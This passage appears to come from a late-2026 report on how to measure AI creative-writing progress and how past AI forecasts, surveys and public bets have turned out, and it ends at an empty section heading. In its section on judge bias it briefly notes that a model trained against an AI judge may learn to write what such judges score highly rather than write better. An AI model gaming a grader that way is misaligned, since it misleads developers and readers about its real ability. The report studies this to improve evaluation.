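Such a judge can greatly exaggerate progress. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth* also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and its automatic judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people chose it 55% of the time. The researchers had picked this judge because its scores correlated fairly well (0.64) with human ratings of older stories, but that agreement did not hold once the stories were closer in quality.

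Judges also favour familiar style. The model that Tutone and colleagues used as a judge gave all 100 AI stories a perfect 5 for creativity, so it could not have detected any improvement in a later model. On the human stories, its ratings for surprise had almost no relation to people's ratings.

Length is another source of bias. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the usual advantage of longer answers at roughly 10–20%, and a judge's preference for models from its own family at roughly 10–25%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the length bias differs between model families, so no single correction works for every judge.

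In *POLARIS* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored its own stories against those of the paper's much smaller model, giving itself 72.4 for quality and the smaller model 52.1. Much of that gap may be real, but the scores can't separate quality from any bias GPT-5.4 has towards its own writing. Even with the names hidden, a judge may recognise a model's style. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was right about 60% of the time when identifying which of 34 AI models had written a text.

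The cause of self-preference is unclear. Post-training might give a model a single set of preferences that shapes both its writing and its judgments. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this idea on 1,389 very short stories by small models. Post-training made the models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing.

Training can make all these biases worse. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) has Claude Opus 4.1 act as an expert critic and score stories from 0 to 100 for a model being trained to write. If a benchmark then uses a similar judge, a higher score may only mean that the model has learned to write what such judges score highly.

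Automatic scores are still useful for some qualities. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), they correlated with human ratings on all five qualities tested, most strongly for structure, but the two methods gave different sets of stories the higher originality score. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) reports a correlation with human scores of 0.55 for long stories overall and 0.38 for style and creativity. A forecaster can use a model to check whether a long story is coherent, but people should judge style and originality.

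### Similar answers from different models

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 give similar answers. The models listed unusual uses for everyday objects and answered 100 open-ended requests from real users. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between answers from different companies' models.

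For the unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For the real requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction was the same in all 1,000 reruns with different selections of models. But each model answered each prompt only once. The method also measures meaning more than style, so it can't show whether the prose itself has become more alike.

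AI help can also make people's work more alike. Patel and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers judged stories to be better when the writers had received AI ideas, but those stories resembled one another more. A publisher who wants one competent story gains from this kind of help, but a magazine that wants twenty different ones may not.

### Two explanations for slow gains

One explanation is that prose, unlike code, has no automatic check for developers to train models against. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Birchtree's *Code is easy, writing is hard (for a robot)*, adds that even an unusual piece of code involves far fewer choices than a paragraph of prose. The DeepSeek comparison fits this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 shares a base model with V3 and had much more training in reasoning, but readers chose its stories only 43% of the time. The interval around that figure does include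 50%.

The other explanation is that AI companies have put little effort into literary writing because coding and office work pay better. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, blames both the way developers train models and the markets they serve.

Some evidence suggests that current training holds back writing ability the models already have. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) finds that models choose more predictable words than professional authors do. The gap is larger in post-trained models than in base models, which have had only pretraining. The essayist gwern, in *mode collapse*, suggests that this ability could emerge suddenly if someone released a strong new base model.

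Targeted work can also improve AI writing. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) tested an AI system that wrote scripts for short dramas before and after building a library of writing skills. Afterwards, five readers still preferred the human script in 47 of 75 comparisons and the AI script in 21, but the human lead had shrunk considerably. The one professional screenwriter preferred the AI script in 9 of 15 pairs. Two of the five readers co-wrote the paper, so the result needs repeating with outside readers.

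The explanations lead to different forecasts for the next two years:

- **No automatic check.** Prose improves slowly however much companies spend, and falls further behind code. Scores from model judges rise much faster than readers' ratings.
- **Little effort.** Prose improves abruptly when a company decides to work on it, perhaps within a single release. Models made for writers beat stronger general models.

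The fine-tuning experiment favours the second explanation, at least for style. It needed no automatic check because the authors' books served as examples. But the method only works for an existing voice, and the passages were too short to test whether the model could plot a story. A company could therefore remove familiar chatbot mannerisms quite soon, while original novels improve much more slowly.

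### Verdicts in late 2026

Critics see little progress. thezvi wrote in an earlier essay, *on writing 2*, that AI has "terrible taste", and thezvi's low opinion of AI prose has barely changed since. Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator thinks AI is getting worse at writing. According to Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, Lambert suspects that AI is getting worse at prose with a strong voice, but he considers it useful for filler and marketing copy.

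Even some people who build the models expect little of the models' writing. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, Sun (2026) recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman guessed GPT-7 might write only "a real poet's okay poem".

Others see clear improvement. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about building a storytelling tool with writers, says that new models seem to write better fiction, though it lists clichés, missing subtext and predictable endings among writers' complaints. Dan Hendrycks and Kelsey Piper also praise recent models, but none of these judgments comes from a blind comparison. Critics who know that a machine wrote a text may also rate it lower, as the Villanova readers did.

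### A test to repeat every six months

A reader can get better evidence than these verdicts with 50 prompts and five patient friends.

1. **Fix the prompts.** Write 50 requests for short stories, scenes or essays of about 400 words, and keep them private so that no model can train on them.
2. **Save a baseline.** Run all 50 now on the best available model, with no extra instructions. Keep the first answer each time, even if it is bad.
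3. **Make blind pairs.** Six months later, run the same prompts on the best new model. Remove titles and formatting, check that the two texts are of similar length, and shuffle which comes first.
4. **Use several judges.** Five people choose the better text in each pair, and the majority decides. At least two of them should edit or teach writing. Each judge has to read about 40,000 words, which takes around three hours.
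5. **Check for sameness.** Run one of the prompts 20 times on each model and count how often a name, a setting or an ending recurs.

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the change. If the new model's true win rate is p, then an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

| True win rate of the new model | Pairs needed |
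|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

These are numbers of pairs, not votes, because extra votes on the same pair add much less information. In the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, seven readers cast 140 votes on 20 pairs. The margin of error would have been about 8 points if the votes were independent, but it was 17, so the 140 votes gave about as much information as 32 independent votes.

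With 50 pairs, the new model must win at least 33 for the result to count as a real change for this panel. A model with a true win rate of 70% will reach 33 wins about four times in five, but one with a true win rate of 60% will do so only about one time in four. A single test would therefore usually miss an improvement as small as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Small gains become detectable if each new model is compared with the original baseline instead of its immediate predecessor. Suppose each half-year's best model beats the last one 60% of the time. If those gains add up as the Elo scale assumes, the best model after two years will beat the baseline about 83% of the time, and 50 paired comparisons will almost certainly be enough to detect the improvement.

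## How accurate surveys and forecasting tournaments have been

Researchers have run several large surveys and contests on AI progress since 2016, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most of the settled questions are about benchmarks, and a few cover revenue, public opinion or creative work.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results. AI Digest recruited most of the participants through X and its own newsletter, and they were not a neutral sample. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

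OpenAI announced its model o3 while people were still answering, which sharply raised two of the starting scores.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
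| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Among the benchmarks, the forecast for Cybench was the least accurate. It implied that the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks would triple, but the ratio rose more than eightfold. Of the few dozen people who explained their numbers, some called the tasks hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny.

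The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that companies train models specifically for this test, and that scores rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI considers both arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score stopped at 81%. The forecast was early but not badly wrong, since Claude Mythos Preview passed 88% about three months after the deadline.

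The two near-perfect forecasts were partly lucky. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, but nobody tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before o3 were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high. The OSWorld result is also hard to interpret, because the benchmark's developers changed most of the tasks in July.

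The median revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an old baseline. The $4.7 billion baseline included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline and closed about 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold.

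The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge forecasters' skill.

Some participants also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the true answer 80% of the time. Their intervals contained it 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, 73% for public concern, and 58% for revenue. These percentages are less reliable than the number of participants suggests, because everyone answered the same seven questions and one surprising result could fall outside many intervals at once.

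People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. AI Futures Project reports that three of its staff, who ranked well overall, did worst on the coding and machine-learning benchmarks, where they had predicted too much progress.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

Earlier forecasters did much worse on benchmarks. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasts were for scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model at the time of the commission scored 6.9%, and MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

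For June 2022, the forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. They had expected MATH scores to reach about 50% only in 2025. Their forecast was close on a video recognition test (73.0% forecast, 75.3% actual) and too optimistic about how well models would recognise images altered to fool them (70.4% forecast, 66.6% actual).

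The jump on MATH came from a single model, Google's Minerva, whose results came out on the day the question closed. If Google had waited another day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The apparent accuracy of a forecast for a single date can therefore depend on one company's release schedule.

Some forecasters did better in the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' predictions for June 2023, when the scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The forecasting site Metaculus did well on both. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods could already have achieved about 74%. AI experts who wrote down formal forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy, did considerably better than he had expected. Informal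 conversations had led him to think experts were even worse than the paid forecasters.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

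| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same general improvement in language models raised all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Forecasters were surprised partly because their information was out of date. Steinhardt found that in the first round, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about the time they answered, and many of them didn't know about it. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but the forecasts were still too low.

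These forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

Across the 38 settled questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extension. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which these rules predict well. Assuming no change would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks, so only trend extension is worth copying.

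*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 settled questions from a separate tournament and found no overall bias, but the errors varied with the kind of question. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all these questions measured AI progress. Some of the computing questions, for example, were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The results therefore don't necessarily show that AI does better on tests than in the world.

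Prieto also found that forecasts about two years ahead scored no worse than those less than a year ahead, but accuracy was low at both distances. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the whole site. A forecast that spreads the probability evenly over all the possible answers scores zero.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

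In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader noted in a comment on the article that the set had only 15. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one. The median forecast of 14% amounts to two, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. A score of five out of 15 has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points either way, and because only the highest score counts, one model's lucky run can determine the result. The experts' forecasts were too low, but a gap of three problems is weak evidence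 of how far they misjudged coding ability in general.

Their forecasts of METR's longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 are better evidence. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Mythos Preview's horizon of 3.1 hours had passed the public's median before the survey closed, and a horizon about 15% longer would pass the other two.

The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December, up from the survey's 1.5-hour baseline, implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original long-run rate. If the starting point is Mythos Preview instead, the same rate gives about 7 hours by the end of 2026, and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November gives about 15 hours. The year isn't over, but the expert forecast will almost certainly prove too low.

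The panel's longer forecast looks even weaker. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from the 3.4 hours for 2026 to eight hours on the experts' date would mean the doubling time lengthened from months to about three years, and METR's data showed no sign of such a slowdown.

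Mathematics has produced the panel's largest surprise so far. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems, each with a $1 million prize. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI resolved the question in November 2026. A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year, so the experts were right to think a solution more likely than not, but they probably expected it in the 2030s. Many of those who gave high probabilities had also named a different problem, the Navier–Stokes equations.

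In February 2026 the institute wrote that its panelists expected AI to surpass top human forecasters within a few years, a summary that Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticised as too simple. By July several models' scores were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters', according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every bot, so AI roughly matches top forecasters but has not clearly surpassed the best of them.

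### Hit songs and bestselling novels

Creative milestones appear in few forecasting exercises. The main exceptions are two surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which asked 352 AI researchers in 2016 and about 740 in 2022 when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded both surveys up to 2023. The table gives the years by which the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of success.

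| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Can it be graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for a high-school history class | 2023 | 2025 | Yes; Alexander dates it to 2023 |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Only by judgment |
| Song indistinguishable from one by Taylor Swift | 2026 | 2027 | With a blind test |
| Novel that becomes a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not yet |

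The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted the date of the essay milestone exactly. Across all the milestones Alexander could grade, their predictions were too early six times and too late six times. The 2022 group did far worse. Nine milestones arrived sooner than they predicted and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% ranges. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years. They also gave future dates for some milestones that AI had already met, such as writing simple sorting programs in Python, which they expected in 2025 but AI managed in 2021.

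Alexander suspects that many respondents in both years picked a time that sounded reasonable, such as five to ten years for a task of medium difficulty. Such guesses happened to be accurate in 2016 but not in 2022, when some of those tasks were months away. If he is right, the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts is weak evidence that AI researchers can predict creative progress a decade ahead.

The song milestones are due about now, but chart positions can't show whether either has been met. The researchers were asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. A song could be good enough for the Top 40 and never chart because nobody promoted it. Deezer's listening test, which almost nobody passed, suggests that AI music was close to that standard by late 2025. If so, the 2016 survey's date was about right and the 2022 survey's date was too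 late. The Taylor Swift question needs a stricter test, with listeners who know her work well.

Wording also had a large effect on the answers. In 2016, researchers who were asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a Top 40 song gave a median answer of ten years. Researchers who were asked for the probability of this happening within ten years gave a median answer of 27.5%. People who cite the survey as predicting a hit song in 2026 are using the more confident of the two answers.

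The forecast date for AI writing a bestselling novel moved 14 years earlier between the surveys, one of the largest shifts on the list. The fine-tuned models beat trained writers only in short passages. A bestseller also needs buyers, and a famous name on the cover might sell a mediocre text. LEAP's survey includes Pulitzer-worthy novels in its "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 but groups them with several other achievements, so it gives no separate forecast for fiction.

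### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

People who follow AI often say that forecasters always underestimate it. The settled questions don't support "always".

| Kind of question | Too low | Close | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and contests | Cybench, OSWorld, MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Mathematical Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro | RE-Bench, FrontierMath, video recognition | SWE-bench Verified, altered images |
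| Real-world effects and inputs | Company revenue | | Public concern, research papers, computing power |
| Creative milestones | School essay (2022 survey) | School essay (2016 survey) | |

Benchmark forecasts were too low much more often than too high, but the low forecasts came mostly from certain forecasters. The AI Digest participants followed the field closely, and on five benchmarks they were too low twice and too high once. The largest misses came from people who started from an old score, had not heard of a recent model, or relied on how hard a task seemed. Starting from the latest result and extending the recent trend removes much of that bias. Adding a large upward correction would then repeat the overestimate of those who predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified.

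Forecasters still have a reason to leave more room for error above a benchmark forecast than below it, because a record score can't fall and one release can raise it a lot, as Minerva did on MATH.

Forecasts of real-world effects have erred in both directions. Forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. Naam's comparison of benchmark projections with real work provides an example of overestimation in coding. A forecaster who raises a benchmark forecast because earlier ones were too low should therefore not raise the forecast of hours saved by the same proportion. The forecast intervals for revenue contained the actual figure too rarely, which is a reason to give such forecasts wider intervals instead.

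There are almost no past forecasts about creative work to check against results. The only milestone in the table that has clearly been resolved is writing a school essay, which is closer to routine writing than to art. One survey predicted the year correctly and the other was off by two years. Error margins from coding benchmarks can't be applied to forecasts about films, songs or novels in 2028, and those forecasts should have wide margins in both directions until more questions about creative work are resolved.

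## How public predictions and bets have turned out

In a survey, many people answer the same question and every answer is kept. The predictions that get quoted usually come from one person, who chose the subject and the date and often grades the result too. A fair comparison judges enthusiasts and sceptics by the same rule. A prediction is right if the event it describes, in the ordinary sense of its words, happened by its date. If the event happened later, the prediction was wrong, though the length of the delay is worth recording. A prediction without a date or a threshold can't be graded.

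### AI writing 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He was talking about programming as a job and did not say whose code he meant (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

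Whether the prediction came true depends on that missing detail. After the six months, the news site The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, which used industry surveys to estimate AI's share of all code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* covered only Anthropic in October 2025 and was based partly on conversations with the company's staff.

| Code counted | AI's share in autumn 2025 |
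|---|---|
| All code in production, anywhere | 20–25% |
| All code, anywhere | about 40% |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared projects | about 50% |
| The same, for a minority of Anthropic's teams | about 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | probably closer to 90% than 50% |

All five figures are rough estimates, but only the narrowest and loosest interpretations of the prediction come near 90%, so it was wrong at its deadline. Amodei still said that autumn that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. He added that this applied to many teams and "not uniformly", but news reports mostly left that out.

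Amodei's prediction was early by months. Redwood Research expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code between 9 and 15 months after the prediction. In the tenth month, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said that AI wrote all of his code, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. Daring Fireball had saved the prediction for its anniversary, expecting it to look laughable, but its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei was wrong mainly in being too facile. The twelve-month part can't be graded, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen, which is compatible with any outcome.

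Even a correct prediction would have been weak evidence of usefulness. If a programmer still writes 1,000 lines a month by hand and has AI add 9,000 lines of code for charts that nobody needed before, AI writes 90% of the code but the programmer gets little more done. Redwood Research guessed, without a measurement, that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. One reader, who also had no measurement, replied that merged code has to pass review, so a gain below fourfold would be surprising.

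### An AI research intern by September 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman announced an internal goal of having "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026", running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips. He called the goal "plausible" on the livestream where he first announced it (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026), but he also wrote that "we may totally fail at this goal" (Kellogg, *Bluesky Thread*, 2025).

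OpenAI declared on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result.

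The definition is also easy to satisfy. It doesn't mention the chips, and it gives no success rate, so an agent that completes a three-day task once in ten attempts might qualify. A manager would expect a human intern to succeed more than occasionally. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

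OpenAI met the goal on its own terms, and nobody can grade it on any others because Altman's announcement didn't say what an intern had to do. OpenAI's next goal is "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Using that as a forecast would require specifying now what the researcher would have to do, how often it would have to succeed, and who outside OpenAI would check.

### A 24-hour time horizon

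Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast was much easier to grade. Her median for METR's longest reported 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She started from the record of about five hours and extended the trend since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, to get slightly under 20 hours. She raised that to 24 in case the faster recent trend was real.

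By 5 March, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought the forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it. She based this large revision partly on one noisy estimate, and Lee warned in April that nobody could tell whether the jump was real or a statistical artefact.

Later results support the direction of her revision. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, although only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November, 16 hours in April would become about 85 hours by the end of December. Faisal's report that GPT-6 Astra can do work that takes a person about a work week suggests 40 hours or more. The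 original median was almost certainly too low, and the result will probably be at or above the top of her 15-to-40-hour range. It is less clear that the horizon will pass 100 hours.

Most of the error came from the choice of trend. A four-month doubling time, counted from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, would have given a forecast of about 47 hours. Cotra had some reason for caution, because her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on nearly every benchmark. She graded those forecasts in Planned Obsolescence, along with a revenue forecast of $17 billion, which was below the actual $30.5 billion.

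Whether another forecast came true depends on the success rate required. In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026". He was right months early at a 50% success rate, but wrong at 80%, where METR's figure for Mythos Preview was 3.1 hours.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, but their median estimates were later. People often cite the scenario as a prediction that it would happen in 2027.

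Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its first nine months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress overall had moved at about 0.65 times the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 0.75. The scenario predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

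The overall grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the AI Futures Project averaged within each category before combining them. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower, less flattering figure it got by averaging within categories.

They were less strict about the time horizon. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they published, which contained an error. Under the rule used here, the grade is 0.66 because readers could only have planned around the published curve.

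The end of 2026 will be a harder test. In the same typical run, the 80% horizon reaches about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by then. Projecting Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours forward at METR's latest rate gives about 17 hours. The scenario's revenue forecast of $55 billion for the leading company looks much more accurate, since OpenAI was at about $50 billion in late November.

On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that reality was ahead of the scenario in one respect. The team calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before the update, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately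 slow down.

The earlier grade covers 15 published quantities, while the November grade depends on METR's guess about the cause of a speed-up at a single company. The November grade is a reason to raise the upper end of a forecast's range, but the earlier misses still count as misses.

### Pictures, songs and films

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, bet a reader $100 that image generators would follow complicated prompts within three years. The bet used five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten pictures.

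After three months, he announced that he had won, citing pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and readers found other errors. When professional graders at the data company Surge AI also disagreed with him, he withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In July 2025 he reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes correctly. Its image generator had come out that March, two and a half years after his first claim and about two months before the deadline.

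The bet was well written, with fixed prompts, a set number of attempts and a pass mark, but it still led to an argument because one of the bettors was judging the pictures. People who want a picture to pass tend to accept one that is only nearly correct. Alexander's prediction for the next three years was right, but he misjudged the pictures he already had.

Forecasts about the reception of creative work are harder to settle. In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a film made "with significant use of AI" would win "major audience praise" and spark a backlash. The short film *Thanksgiving Day* won a festival's public vote, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to screen it after protests. The report graded this prediction partly right because broad acclaim was not established. That grade seems fair, but "major" and "significant" are vague enough to justify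 almost any grade. A backlash also reflects how people feel about AI films, which can change even if the tools don't.

In 2023 the report predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024. It later graded this prediction correct, citing two songs, but neither met the condition. "Heart on My Sleeve" came out before the prediction, and the other song reached only number 27 in Germany. The report also made two failed predictions about games built around generative AI, one that such a game would be a breakout success and one that such a game would be the most-watched title on Twitch.

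These misses are weak evidence about the quality of the tools. A hit game needs years of development and a large audience, so a forecast about hits can fail even if the tools improve quickly. Questions like Alexander's, which test what a tool can make on request, are more useful to someone deciding whether to use one.

### Predictions of a plateau

The best-known sceptical claim is the title of a 2022 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, "Deep learning is hitting a wall". The claim has no date or threshold, so it can't be graded strictly. As a forecast about coding tools, it would have been badly wrong, because the best model solved about 2% of the original SWE-bench in 2023 and 94% of its easier, cleaned-up version in April 2026.

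Marcus says the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and he credits much of the recent progress to additions such as code interpreters and automatic checks. He has a point, but people who pay for a coding tool get the additions as well as the model. A forecaster who expected flat performance because of the essay would have been wrong, even if Marcus was right about scaling.

Marcus did better with a dated prediction. He wrote that no single system would solve more than four of the ten "Marcus-Brundage tasks" by the end of 2025. These tasks, from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor judges that AI could perhaps do one of them, so Marcus was right. But coding scores rose steeply that year, so his correct prediction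 doesn't show that progress had plateaued.

Other cautious forecasts have failed. Taylor predicted in 2023 that AI would still be unable to solve a certain kind of word puzzle, easy for people, in 2025. She counts that prediction as wrong and says she underestimated reasoning models. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years and reach two work weeks around the start of 2028. If METR's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time holds, the horizon will reach two work weeks about a year sooner.

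One sceptical prediction that is still open is Taylor G. Lunt's claim that AI "will not substantially speed up software development projects" by the end of 2027. "Substantially" is too vague to check, as it would be in an optimist's forecast. But Lunt gives one example that can be checked, predicting that nobody will be making games of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027.

### Two larger records

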